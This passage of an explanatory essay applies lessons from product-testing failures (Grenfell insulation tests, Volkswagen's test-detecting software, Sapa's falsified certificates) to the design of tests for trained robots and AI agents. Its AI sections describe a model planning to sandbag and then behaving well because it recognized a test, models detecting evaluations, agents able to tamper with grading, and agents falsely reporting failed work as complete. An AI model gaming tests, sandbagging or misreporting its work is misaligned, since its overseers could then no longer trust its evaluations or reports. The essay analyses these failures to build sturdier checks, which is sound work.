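But a threat can deter a supplier even if no one carries it out, whereas a policy of this kind learns only from penalties it receives, so it must fold some seals and get caught before it can learn not to. If a batch of training attempts contains ten folded seals, there is an 82% chance that the engineer cuts open none of them, and training on that batch favors folding. The rare batches with a penalty have to reverse that effect. If F is large enough, training still discourages folding on average, but it may be slow and erratic, and raising F makes the rare corrections larger without making them more frequent. Cutting open more joints is therefore better than raising the penalty, although the two look interchangeable in the inequality. A language model that reads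 about a penalty in its instructions might respond to the threat itself, but a pressing robot's policy cannot.

Training can also lower d instead of the amount of cheating, by favoring folds that the inspection misses.

Once training ends, rejection no longer affects the policy. Tightened inspection gives a supplier a reason to repair its machines, but a fixed policy keeps pressing shafts the same way. Switching rules can still protect whoever uses the joints, because they require more checks when failures increase and eventually require taking the robot out of service. The rules are also meant to put pressure on the producer, and here they can do that only to the people who train and sell the robot. Those people own things and can lose contracts, so a factory that buys a trained robot can write penalties and warranties into the contract as it would for any other machine.

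ISO intends its scheme for lots that one producer makes with one process, and has buyers apply it separately to each process. By analogy, a retrained policy is a new process, even if the robot and the vendor are the same. It should start again at normal inspection, even if the previous version's good record had allowed buyers to skip inspecting some lots.

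## Making sure the test represents normal production and use

The rule that 299 straight passes give 95% confidence in a failure rate below 1% holds only if the tested joints are a random sample of those the supplier delivers. It fails if the supplier made the tested joints with special care, or switched to a cheaper seal after the test. It also fails if a trained robot presses differently in the test bay than on the production line.

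*The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), a volume of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, gives detailed evidence on prepared samples and changed products. The public inquiry investigated a fire that killed 72 people in a London apartment block in June 2017, and this volume covers the materials on the building's outside walls. Plastic-cored cladding panels were the main reason the fire spread so fast, and the foam insulation behind them contributed. Nearly all of the foam came from Celotex, and the rest came from its competitor Kingspan.

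### Celotex's test wall

Official guidance said that insulation on buildings over 18 m tall should be of "limited combustibility", a standard that plastic foam can't meet. The alternative was BS 8414, a fire test of a complete wall. A laboratory lights a fire against a large test wall that includes the cladding, insulation and fire barriers. The wall passes only if the temperature at a certain row of sensors stays below 600°C for a set time and flames don't come over the top. A pass applies only to that exact combination of parts.

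Celotex's first wall failed in February 2014, when flames came over the top after 26 minutes. A second wall passed in May. For this one, the company used cladding panels 12 mm thick instead of 8 mm and narrowed the gaps between them. It also added 6 mm boards of magnesium oxide, which doesn't burn, but only at the row of temperature sensors and at the top of the wall. It covered these boards with the thinner panels to keep the surface nearly level.

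The test report listed the wall's parts but left out the magnesium oxide boards, although one photograph showed them. Celotex asked the laboratory to remove the photograph. The laboratory kept it, and two reviewers approved the report without noticing the mismatch. Celotex then told customers in its sales literature that the result covered only the listed parts. A designer who followed this warning would have specified a wall without the boards, which nobody had tested.

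The laboratory was the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government body. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that the BRE employee in charge knew about the boards and deliberately left them out of the report. He denied this. BRE's procedures required staff to compare each wall with its drawings, but the only drawings showed the wall from February, and BRE hadn't trained its test staff to read architectural drawings.

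The rules let a customer test any wall, however unrealistic, so buyers were protected only if the wall was described accurately. BRE maintained that the customer was entirely responsible for the wall's design. The Inquiry found that nothing in the international standard for testing laboratories had prevented BRE from recording every delivery and checking the wall during construction.

Apps's *How the products used in Grenfell Tower's cladding system were tested* reports that, according to Celotex, the wall passed without the extra boards when the test was repeated after the fire. So the foam may have been good enough for that wall all along. But nobody could have known this from the 2014 test, and neither result applies to a wall with different cladding, such as Grenfell Tower's.

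Celotex also selectively reported how well its foam insulated. The relevant standard requires a declared value that at least 90% of production meets. According to the Inquiry, from at least 2009 Celotex took several measurements a day and used the most favorable one. This made the product look better than it was, even if the foam tested was ordinary stock.

### Kingspan's changed foam

A wall containing Kingspan's K15 foam passed the fire test in May 2005. The foam was behind cement-based boards, which were chosen to represent non-combustible cladding in general, although no builder would have used them as cladding. By September 2006, Kingspan was selling K15 with a different chemical make-up and small holes in its foil facing.

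Kingspan's technical director considered the two versions chemically similar and thought the holes were insignificant because they covered less than 0.5% of the surface. But in July 2005 the foil's manufacturer had warned that burning gases could escape through the holes and make the foam behave very differently in a fire.

Kingspan and its partners tested four walls containing the new foam in 2007 and 2008, and all four failed. A Kingspan engineer wrote after the first test that the foam had burned "on its own steam". These walls had different frames and cladding from the 2005 wall, so the failures alone don't prove that the foam was to blame. A small-scale comparison in April 2008 gave more direct evidence. The new foam caught fire sooner and gave off about twice as much heat as the old foam.

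Kingspan nevertheless relied on the 2005 test until October 2020. According to Apps, the company says the newer foam has passed several other tests since the fire.

Kingspan's internal procedure for new versions of its products included fire testing. A manager signed off the fire testing in February 2008, long after sales had begun, and testing continued for years afterwards. He told the Inquiry that signing off meant only that the work was "in hand".

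In July 2014, Kingspan finally passed, but with a trial version of the foam that it never sold. This version used a different gas to form the bubbles, and its foil was twice as thick. There was evidence that an employee had arranged for the "trial" labels to be removed before the foam reached BRE. Kingspan then used the result to sell ordinary K15.

A similar substitution happened with a language model in April 2025. Meta's Llama 4 ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena, but voters saw an experimental version tuned for conversation. Although Meta had labelled it as experimental, many readers assumed the result applied to the model they could download. That model ranked far lower when the site added it.

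### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

In an official emissions test, a car's wheels turn on rollers while its steering wheel stays still. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize such tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of September 2015, the software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the time the engine had been running and the air pressure. It kept nitrogen oxide emissions within the limit during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

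Picking cars at random from the factory would not have revealed the problem, because they all had the same software. It was discovered after researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on public roads with measuring equipment on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, stayed within the limit on most routes, so road driving alone couldn't explain the Volkswagens' results.

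Laboratory and road results can also differ even when cars have no software that detects tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared European cars' official carbon dioxide emissions with figures based on drivers' fuel use. Real emissions were about 8% higher than official emissions for new cars in 2001 and about 40% higher by the mid-2010s. The official test at the time used gentle acceleration, and the rules let manufacturers prepare cars in ways that reduced fuel consumption.

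In September 2017, the European Union began to phase in a more demanding laboratory test and a separate road test for nitrogen oxides and other pollutants. At first, a diesel car was allowed to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. In 2020, the EU began lowering this to 1.43 times the limit, with the remaining margin allowing for measurement error in the portable equipment.

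The road test doesn't set a limit for carbon dioxide, and cars still emit more of it in use than their official figures. The European Commission reported in 2024, using data from the cars' own fuel meters, that the excess was about 20% for petrol and diesel cars first registered in 2021. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figures, largely because their owners charged them less often than the official test assumed.

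A robot can pass a test and fail in use even if it doesn't recognize the test. For example, a policy may succeed in a test bay with clean housings at 20°C and fail in a factory with dusty ones at 35°C. Many robot policies also train in a simulator, where conditions may differ from those in use.

### AI systems that recognize tests

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example involving the language model Claude 3.7. In the test, the model read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment. It planned to give some wrong answers, then reasoned that the situation looked like a test of its ethics and gave correct ones. The model behaved well because it recognized the test, so the result is weak evidence of what it would do in real use.

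Later work has measured how well models recognize tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. The best model scored an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding information from a user, when they were aware of being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of experts, concluded that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use.

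Kovařík and colleagues give an example that shows how much this matters. A company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and, if it never writes insecure code in them, uses it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, here meaning that it would deliberately write insecure code in 1% of tasks, chosen at random. If a misaligned assistant behaves the same way in tests, it passes all 1,000 with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, so a clean record cuts the odds of misalignment from even to about 1 in 23,000.

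Now suppose that a misaligned assistant recognizes some tests and behaves well in those. If u is the share of tests that it fails to recognize, p its rate of insecure code in real use, and n the number of tests, the odds of misalignment after a clean record are

$$(1-up)^n : 1$$

With the same 1,000 tests and p at 1%, this gives:

| Tests that the assistant fails to recognize | Chance that it is misaligned after passing them all |
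|---|---|
| 100% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 27% |
| None | 50% |

The company can still learn from the tests even if the assistant recognizes half of them, but not if it recognizes them all.

A cleverer assistant might choose p to do the most harm. If it can't tell tests from real use, it has to take the same risk in both, and the expected number of insecure results is

$$10{,}000 \times p\,(1-p)^{1000}$$

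The expected number of insecure results is greatest when p is about 0.1%, where it reaches 3.7. The tests therefore limit the expected damage, just as sorting rejected lots limits the defects that a buyer receives. But an assistant that recognizes every test could make all 10,000 results insecure.

A system can behave differently during a test without understanding that it is being tested. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The experimenters wanted to stop the organisms from copying too quickly, so they measured the copying rate during test periods. The organisms evolved to copy slowly during those periods and quickly the rest of the time.

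Something similar could happen to the pressing robot. If engineers check for folded seals only when the test bay's bright lamp is on, and the reward depends on those checks, training may produce a policy that folds seals whenever the lamp is off. Engineers can look for such cues by training a simple classifier to tell test recordings from factory recordings, using only the inputs the robot receives. If the classifier succeeds, the policy could have learned the same difference. Failure doesn't rule this out, because a better classifier might succeed. Switching the lamp on and off at random during both testing and production would remove that particular cue.

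### Which remedy fits which failure

Campbell, a critic of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, argues in *Compliance, Criminality, and Climate Change Policy in the Grenfell Tower Fire* that it didn't distinguish sufficiently between different forms of non-compliance. Whatever that means for blame, the distinctions matter for anyone designing a test, because a remedy that would have exposed one of these cases would have missed others:

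| Case | Buyer picks the sample from normal stock | Maker reports changes and tests again | Test matches conditions of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celotex's extra boards, 2014 | No, the foam itself was the ordinary product | No | Yes, if the wall is built like a real one |
| Kingspan's changed foam, 2006 | No, the 2005 sample was genuine at the time | Yes | Not without a new test |
| Kingspan's trial foam, 2014 | Yes | No, the foam on sale hadn't changed | No |
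| Volkswagen's software | No, every car had it | No | Yes |

The buyer should choose test items at random after the supplier has finished making them, or buy them from an ordinary shop. The buyer also has to keep control of the items until the test so that nobody can swap them. The equivalent for an AI model is to test it through an ordinary customer's account. If the tester has the model's files, comparing cryptographic fingerprints (short codes computed from the files) can show whether the delivered files are identical to the ones tested. This is easier than checking foam, whose chemistry can change without any visible sign.

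**Choosing the time.** An unannounced visit gives a supplier less opportunity to prepare. The body that accredited BRE rarely made such visits, according to the Inquiry. It planned to watch a BS 8414 test every year from 2011 to 2016 but watched only one, in 2016. Surprise matters more for a model that a company runs on its own servers than for a fixed set of model files, because the company can change the hosted model or treat a known tester's requests differently.

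**Testing again after a change.** Requiring makers to report changes isn't enough if they decide which changes count. When Celotex changed an ingredient on one production line in 2012, it didn't tell the certification body, which had asked to be told of changes to the formula. Kingspan's engineers knew about the holes in the foil but thought them too small to matter. A safer rule is to report every change and compare the old and new versions with a quick test, then run the full test if they differ or if the quick test can't detect the likely problem.

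The UK Government's *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (2026) proposes requiring manufacturers to give certifiers and test laboratories any relevant past results, including failures, and to share later results. Certifiers would have to take reasonable steps to keep their certificates up to date. Under such rules, Celotex would have had to disclose its failed wall test from February 2014, and Kingspan its failures from 2007 and 2008.

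The robot needs a new test after its policy is retrained. It also needs one after a change of camera, gripper or seal supplier, because that changes the system around the policy even if the policy stays the same.

The cladding panels on Grenfell Tower show how much an apparently minor difference between test and use can matter. Builders could either rivet the panels flat or fold them into shallow boxes and hang them on rails, as they did at Grenfell. According to Apps, the riveted panels received the European grade B in tests in 2004, while the folded ones burned so violently that they received no grade. The manufacturer, Arconic, dismissed the second test as a "rogue result" and marketed the panels as grade B.

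An engineer testing the robot should therefore run it at the factory's speed, with ordinary seals and housings from several suppliers, and include the hottest and dustiest days. There is direct evidence from AI systems that tests need realistic conditions, since models have behaved differently when they recognized a test. The argument for using buyers' methods to draw samples and trigger new tests is mostly by analogy.

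### Secret and published tests

Celotex knew where the temperature sensors would be and placed its extra boards there. If BRE had chosen the sensor positions at random after construction, Celotex would have had to protect much more of the wall, at greater cost. Secrecy makes a test harder to game this way, but random positions would also make it harder to compare walls.

Secrecy has other drawbacks. An honest supplier can't prepare for requirements it doesn't know, or challenge a mistake in a test it can't see. If a secret test of the joints used the wrong air pressure, it might reject good seals for years. Repeated attempts also make the test less secret.

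Publication lets outsiders find mistakes. Before Celotex ran its own tests, it and a cladding company had both concluded that Kingspan's 2005 wall was unrepresentative. The consultancy Wintech also questioned Kingspan's claims. These critics knew how the test worked, but Kingspan was reluctant to show anyone its report. Celotex likewise gave customers a shortened report with no photographs of its wall. In both cases the method was public, but buyers couldn't see the details of what had been tested, which they needed more.

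Publishing a test for language models is also risky because later models may train on its questions and answers. A high score may then reflect memorization more than skill.

A compromise is to publish the requirements, the scoring and the full range of test conditions, but draw the specific test cases at random and keep them secret until the test is over. The European road test for cars works somewhat like this. Its rules set limits on temperature, altitude and the mix of roads, but traffic and weather make every drive different.

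Suppose the published range for the robot contains 500 combinations of housing, temperature and starting position. If the engineer always tests the same 50, a policy that works only on those will pass every time. But if the engineer draws 50 at random for each test, even a policy that works on 450 of the 500 has less than a 1% chance of passing them all. Afterwards the engineer can publish the 50 cases, the results and a full description of the robot so that others can check them. The engineer can then draw a new 50 for the next version.

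## Checking the process and protecting the records

Even a well-chosen test comes after the joint is made, too late to prevent any damage, so manufacturers also control how the work is done. And because somebody has to record the test result, they keep the records away from the people whose work was tested.

### Deming's objection to final inspection

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese manufacturers after the Second World War, thought that factories relied far too much on final inspection. The Deming Institute quotes his book *Out of the Crisis*: "Inspection to improve quality is too late, ineffective, costly." The third of Deming's 14 points for managers is to build quality into the product so that mass inspection is unnecessary.

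Suppose a worn fixture tilts 3% of the shafts. Even if inspectors catch every tilted shaft, the supplier pays for the inspection and scraps three joints in every hundred, and the next lot will be no better. Replacing the fixture saves both costs. Deming guessed from experience that 94% of troubles come from the system, which is management's responsibility. The worn fixture is one such trouble, because the press operator could not straighten the shafts by working more carefully.

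Baudin (2012) objects that *Out of the Crisis* doesn't distinguish inspection by people from automatic testing. People make mistakes, and several inspectors in a row may each rely on the others. Chip makers use automatic equipment instead, and a machine that tests joints for leaks doesn't get tired. The complaint that inspection comes too late also applies less to a robot in training, because the score for one attempt changes how the robot presses the next shaft. But a single result at the end doesn't identify which movement folded the seal.

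Another reply to Deming is that a supplier can meet process requirements on paper. If a buyer asks for a written pressing procedure, operator training certificates and a signed checklist for every shift, the supplier can provide all three without changing anything at the press. Similarly, a Kingspan manager signed off fire testing that was still going on years later.

Measures of a process are proxies too. Hunter's *Distorting the System, Distorting the Data or Improving the System* takes its title from the management writer Brian Joiner's list of three ways to get better figures. Hunter's example is a software company that wants to fix bugs faster. It can distort the system by stopping all new development, or distort the data by starting the clock only once someone has filled in a form correctly. Improving the system is usually the hardest of the three. A process requirement therefore also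 needs a check on the results, at least on a sample.

### Special processes

For some kinds of work, inspecting the finished item can't show whether it is good. The aerospace quality standard AS9100 calls these special processes. According to LRQA, a certification company, they are typically processes, such as welding and heat treatment, whose success can't be confirmed without destroying the item. A weld can look perfect on the surface but contain a spot where the metal never fused. A hardened steel shaft looks much like an unhardened one, and a hardness test on its surface shows little about its core.

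The standard's clause on the subject, reproduced in *8.5.1.2 Validation and Control of Special Processes*, requires the manufacturer to set criteria for approving the process and conditions for keeping the approval, approve the equipment, qualify the people, use specific methods and keep records.

Checking a welding process usually begins with a trial. A welder joins two test pieces while someone records the current, the speed and the temperature of the metal. A laboratory then cuts the weld up, bends it and pulls it apart. If it is strong enough, production welders must keep their settings within a range around the recorded ones, and a change beyond that range requires a new trial. Because testing destroys the trial weld, only the records connect its strength to the welds that customers receive. If the records are false, the trial provides no evidence that those welds are strong.

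Inspection itself can be a special process. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule on packages for radioactive material, *§ 71.119 Control of special processes*, requires qualified people and procedures for non-destructive testing, as well as for welding and heat treatment. This is probably because a careless ultrasonic scan produces the same "no cracks" report as a careful scan of sound metal.

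Pressing the shaft into its bore is a special process in this sense, because no quick check on a finished joint proves it will run for 2,000 hours. The engineer could press a few hundred joints at recorded speeds, temperatures and amounts of grease, run them for the full time, and then hold the robot to those conditions. The trial should include presses in which the robot backs off and realigns the shaft, so that the approved range allows those movements. This use of the controls rests on analogy, because nobody has compared robots trained with and without them.

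### Control charts

A control chart helps show whether an approved process has changed. Someone measures one characteristic at regular intervals and plots the readings in order around a centre line, which marks the average when the process is stable. According to NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, American practitioners usually set the control limits three standard deviations above and below that line. If the readings follow a bell curve, a stable process produces a point outside the limits about once in 370 readings.

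Suppose the robot's peak pressing force averages 300 newtons with a standard deviation of 10, so the limits are 270 and 330. A press that peaks at 340 newtons meets the specification, which allows 400, but it warrants looking for a cause, such as a batch of seals with too little grease. Small changes take longer to detect. If the average rises to 310 newtons, about 2.3% of presses exceed the upper limit, so the first alarm takes 44 presses on average.

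Patterns inside the limits also matter. In an example from NIST, the first 25 of 30 points lie above the centre line and the last five below it. In a stable process, 25 or more of 30 points fall on the same side about once in 3,000 series.

The limits are based on the process's own past readings, not on the joint's purpose. A policy that folds every seal in the same way would still produce a steady chart. The engineer therefore has to establish that the joints are good before using a chart to check that nothing has changed. The chart is also of little use during training, because training is supposed to change the process.

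### Rewarding progress towards the goal

The closest equivalent to process control during training is a reward for progress while the task is under way. Let Φ(s) be an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how far the task has advanced in situation s. For the shaft, it could be the depth divided by 25 mm. Some ways of turning this number into a reward make finishing the task a bad choice.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a simulated bicycle rider from 1998 that learned to ride in circles because it earned rewards for moving towards its destination and lost nothing for moving away.

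A reward equal to the change in progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the next situation, fixes this, because moving away now costs as much as moving closer earns. But Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, show that it creates another problem when later rewards count for less. If γ is the discount factor and Φₜ is the progress at step t, the total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(\Phi_{t+1}-\Phi_t) = -\Phi_0 + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi_t$$

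The right-hand side is largest for a robot that reaches high progress early and stays there. Completing the task has no special value, so a robot that has nearly finished may stop rather than risk a setback.

Potential-based shaping removes this incentive. It keeps a separate reward for success and adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over T steps, all the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

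If the task goes on indefinitely, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. The second depends only on where the robot started, so the robot's actions can't change it. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) uses this to prove that the best policy with the added term is also the best policy without it. If an attempt can end, the designer has to set Φ to zero at the end. Otherwise the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, and the robot earns a bonus for ending an attempt with the task nearly finished.

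In an invented example with γ at 0.99, the shaft is 90% of the way in. The robot can hold it there forever or make a final push, which completes the joint 80% of the time and otherwise ruins it, ending the attempt with no progress.

| Reward at each step | Value of holding | Value of pushing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for success, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Progress itself | 90 | 0.80 |
| Change in progress | 0 | −0.10 |
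| Success plus potential-based shaping | −0.90 | −0.10 |

The second and third rewards make holding the better choice. With shaping, pushing is better than holding by 0.80, the same margin as with the reward for success alone.

Tan and colleagues tested the idea with a model that estimates progress from several camera views. On three real-world tasks, their full method succeeded 85.0% of the time. Without the shaping, success fell to 41.3%, because the robots reached a good-enough state and stopped. On ten simulated tasks, their method ended at about the same success rate as a reward for success alone (81.0% against 79.9%), but it reached most of that rate in 395 attempts instead of 560. This is consistent with shaping that speeds up learning without changing the goal.

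As with Tsao and colleagues' method, however, the added term can't correct a flawed success check. To avoid having a person watch every attempt, Tan and colleagues count a task as complete when the same model estimates progress of at least 0.95, so the model's mistakes become part of the goal. Their optional safeguard estimates progress once from the starting image and once from the goal image, and gives the result less weight when the two disagree. Disagreement suggests that the situation is unfamiliar, but both estimates come from one model and may be wrong in the same way.

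### Progress scores after a wrong move

Progress is easy to define when an attempt goes well, but much harder when it goes wrong. If the robot drops the shaft next to the bore, the picture may still resemble a late stage of a good attempt. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, August 2026) reported that many failed attempts on real robots reached what looked like a late stage before a drop or a stall, and that progress scores often stayed high afterwards.

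Their alternative scores each movement. From the instruction and four earlier frames, a model trained only on good demonstrations predicts how the scene should change over the next half second. Let v be the predicted change and u the actual one, both written as long lists of numbers computed from the images. The core of the score is

$$\cos(u,v)\times e^{-|\log(\|u\|/\|v\|)|}$$

The first factor is 1 if the two changes point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The second is 1 if the changes are equally large and ½ if one is twice the other. So a shaft that moves in the right direction but twice the correct distance scores ½, and one that slips backwards gets a negative score.

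On 400 recordings, 166 of them failures, Dream2Reward separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.95. Robometer, the visual success detector that had rewarded robots for opening the wrong drawer, scored only slightly lower, at 0.93. Robo-Dopamine's progress model scored 0.41, worse than guessing. The three differed more when scoring individual steps. In poor attempts from another set of recordings, Dream2Reward gave a below-neutral score to 74.5% of steps, Robometer to 41.3% and Robo-Dopamine to 6.1%.

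Zhang and colleagues also trained a simulated robot to close a microwave oven. With Dream2Reward, the robot learned to close it almost every time, and late in training the average score and the true success rate differed by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. With Robo-Dopamine, the robot never learned the task, but its scores still rose, and the difference was 0.222.

This comparison tests Robo-Dopamine under harsher conditions than its designers' own method would. Zhang and colleagues used the progress score directly as the reward (the second row of the table above) and gave the model one camera instead of several. The result is good evidence against rewarding progress itself, but it doesn't test potential-based shaping. On physical robots, policies trained with Dream2Reward succeeded in 34.5% of 200 trials and those trained with Robometer in 28%, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

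Scoring a robot's movements has the same weakness as other process requirements. The robot can make every visible movement correctly and still fold the lip of the seal inside the bore, where no camera can record it.

### Nineteen years of altered results

All these checks assume that the recorded result is the one the test produced. At Sapa Profiles, an Oregon company that made aluminium parts, it often wasn't. Customers relied on tensile tests, which measure the force on a sample as a machine stretches it until it breaks. According to the Department of Justice's 2019 press release *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results*, the company falsified thousands of certificates for hundreds of customers over 19 years.

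From about 1996 to 2006, a plant manager led a scheme to change failing numbers by hand, thousands of times, before they were typed onto certificates. From about 2002 until 2015, the supervisor of the testing laboratory led a second scheme to alter results in the company's computer system. The supervisor also told employees to speed up the test machines and to cut samples in ways that broke the testing standards.

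According to court documents, the employees wanted to hide uneven quality, avoid scrapping metal and delaying production, and raise profits. They also received bonuses that depended partly on a production metric. The case fits Deming's advice to abolish quotas on the factory floor. Deming also told managers to drive out fear. The Deming Institute's *Where There is Fear You Do Not Get Honest Figures* argues that blaming people for bad results makes the figures less honest, but the motives listed in this case are about money.

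NASA attributes two failed launches to Sapa's aluminium. In 2009 and 2011, the protective nose covering of a Taurus XL rocket failed to separate on command, and NASA lost the satellites OCO and Glory, a loss it puts at more than $700 million. The aluminium was in the joint that should have broken open to release the covering. Sapa admitted falsifying certificates but disputes that its metal caused the failures, and nobody has established liability. NASA says it can't retest every component, so it pays suppliers to test and certify some of them.

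### Altered records, broken methods and latitude

Sapa's employees cheated in two ways that call for different remedies, and a supplier has a third option that breaks no rule:

| What the supplier does | Example in a tensile test | What exposes or prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the record | Replaces a failing number with a passing one | Comparing the certificate with the machine's original readings |
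| Breaks the test method | Runs the machine faster than the standard allows | A log of the machine's speed, or a retest of the same metal |
| Exploits latitude in the method | Always uses the fastest speed the standard allows | A stricter method |

Many metals measure slightly stronger when a machine stretches them faster, so the choice of speed can turn a narrow failure into a pass. In the second row, the original readings are genuine and will match the certificate, so a buyer also needs to know how the supplier ran the test. In the third row, only the rule is at fault. Celotex's unrealistic test wall exploited latitude in the test, while the report that left out the fireproof boards was a false record.

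Protecting the records can't replace a good criterion, because a robot that learns to press a shaft so that the force curve looks right still leaves accurate records.

### Agents that can reach their own grades

A software agent often works on the same computer as the tests, so it may be able to change the stored score, alter the program that runs the tests, and copy the expected answers. A pressing robot can't edit files, but it might push a camera aside or press on the depth gauge.

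In November 2026, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, published a test of coding agents in which every verifier treats the agent's code as possibly hostile. It has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps that build on the agent's earlier work. After each step, the grading works roughly as follows:

1. The verifier takes a copy of the agent's work to a separate, isolated environment.
2. It rebuilds the program from the source code and ignores any finished program the agent left behind.
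3. It runs the result under an account that can neither change the score nor read the expected answers, and stops the agent's processes before calculating the score.
4. It gives zero if the program can't be built, if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it should, or if grading takes too long.

Many tests also use inputs the agent has never seen. Where speed counts, the verifier creates new inputs during grading and uses different ones to check the answers and to time the program, so the program can't store its answers during the correctness check and repeat them in the timed run.

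The fourth rule is easy to underrate. Suppose a robot makes 100 joints, 70 of them sound, and something blocks the inspection camera for 20 of the bad ones. If the engineer leaves out joints without a picture, the success rate rises from 70% to 87.5%, and training will favour blocking the camera. If a missing picture counts as a failure, blocking the camera gains nothing. An ordinary camera fault will then sometimes give the robot a zero for a sound joint, but during training that is mostly harmless noise if such faults are rare.

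Zeng and colleagues attacked their own verifiers while building them. Some early versions gave full marks to submissions that had tampered with the grading or copied existing software, and the final versions block the attacks the team found. This is direct evidence that software graders have such gaps and that separation closes them. The team didn't compare these verifiers with unprotected grading, so the results don't show how much less often agents cheat under these rules.

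Agents' own reports are a poor substitute for grading. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. Steps with such a report still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps, so the report added little information. Zeng and colleagues trace many of these errors to agents that checked their work against their own expectations. If an agent misreads a requirement, the tests it writes contain the same misreading. In successful attempts, agents more often compared the program with something independent, such as an official test suite or the behaviour of the original software.

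The lesson applies beyond the Sapa case because the errors can occur without dishonesty. A buyer who relies on a supplier's certificate can be misled by fraud or by an honest supplier who misunderstood the drawing.

### Automatic machines and independent laboratories

After the fraud came to light, Sapa's owners automated the tensile tests and audited all their tensile laboratories in the United States, according to the Department of Justice. An automatic machine can hold the speed fixed and send its reading straight to the record, so nobody has to copy a number. But storing results in a computer doesn't protect them on its own, since the second scheme involved altering them there. The buyer should receive the original readings as the machine produces them, and the supplier's staff shouldn't be able to change them afterwards without leaving a trace.

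Even then, someone chooses which piece of metal to test and cuts the sample. An independent laboratory can check both steps, but only if it picks the metal itself and repeats the whole test. It may still depend on the supplier for business, and it can make mistakes, as BRE did with Celotex's wall.

Retesting every lot would be expensive, but retesting a random selection has a good chance of catching fraud that continues. Suppose a supplier falsifies one certificate in 50, and an independent laboratory retests ten randomly chosen lots a month. The chance of picking at least one falsified lot is 18% in the first month and 91% within a year. The true chance of detection is lower, because some falsified lots will have failed only narrowly and may pass the retest through measurement error.

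The two remedies work well together because they cover different steps. For the robot, the automatic remedy is a program that stores every force curve and leak test where neither the policy nor the team that trains it can change the data. The independent remedy is a second team that takes finished joints from the line at random, measures them with its own instruments and cuts some open. This team should also choose its own methods, because if it repeats the same ten-second leak test, it will pass the same folded seals.

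## Attacking the criterion before use and repairing it afterwards

Accurate records don't help if the criterion itself rewards folded seals. Before production starts, manufacturers look for ways that a product, process or check could fail. Software engineers have recently begun looking for flaws in the tests they give AI agents, by telling other AI models to cheat on them.

### Ranking what could go wrong

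Failure mode and effects analysis is a structured way of listing possible failures. Course slides from FIU (2012), a university in Florida, recommend a team of five to seven people, including outside suppliers. For each thing the product or process must do, the team lists two or three ways it could fail, the effects, the causes, and at least one way to prevent each cause. It then ranks each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, with 10 the worst. The product of the three ranks is the risk priority number. For the pressing robot, the list might begin like this:

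| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seal lip folds and leaks at hour 1,500 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
| Grease smears the outside of the housing | 2 | 9 | 8 | 144 |
| Arm strikes a technician | 10 | 2 | 7 | 140 |
| Shaft stops on a metal chip | 5 | 4 | 2 | 40 |

This measure gives smeared grease a higher priority than an injured technician. Quality Digest (2020) gives a similar example, where a minor annoyance and a failure that can kill the customer both score 240. Multiplying the ranks has no real justification, because ranks only put things in order. *Enhanced Approach for Prioritisation of Failures in Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Al-dalain, Beithou and colleagues, 2024) also lists this weakness. If frequency rank 4 means that one joint in 10,000 fails and rank 8 means that one in 50 fails, doubling the rank means 200 times as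 many failures.

*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed". The US car industry's manual (AIAG, 2008) advised against using the product as the main measure of risk. Its 2019 successor replaced the product with a table of high, medium and low priorities that gives severity the most weight. According to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN) Scores?*, the team must act on a high priority and should act on a medium one.

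The frequency rank is also misleading when a policy is being trained. A lip might fold by chance once in 100,000 presses, but if folding raises the score, training will make it common. Its rank should then be 10, which raises the product from 216 to 720. Luo and colleagues' check before training can find such failures, but like the ranking, it covers only those that someone has listed.

### Inspecting the first article

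In first-article inspection, a manufacturer takes one of the first items from a new production line and compares every characteristic with the drawing. The item must be made with the normal tools and staff. The aerospace standard for this procedure, AS9102, calls for repeating all or part of the inspection after a change in the design, process, tooling or place of manufacture.

An engineer can check the first joints from a newly trained policy the same way, by measuring everything specified on the drawing, including what the reward leaves out, and then cutting the joints open. One good joint doesn't show that failures are rare, but inspecting even one joint can reveal a mistake that affects all of them.

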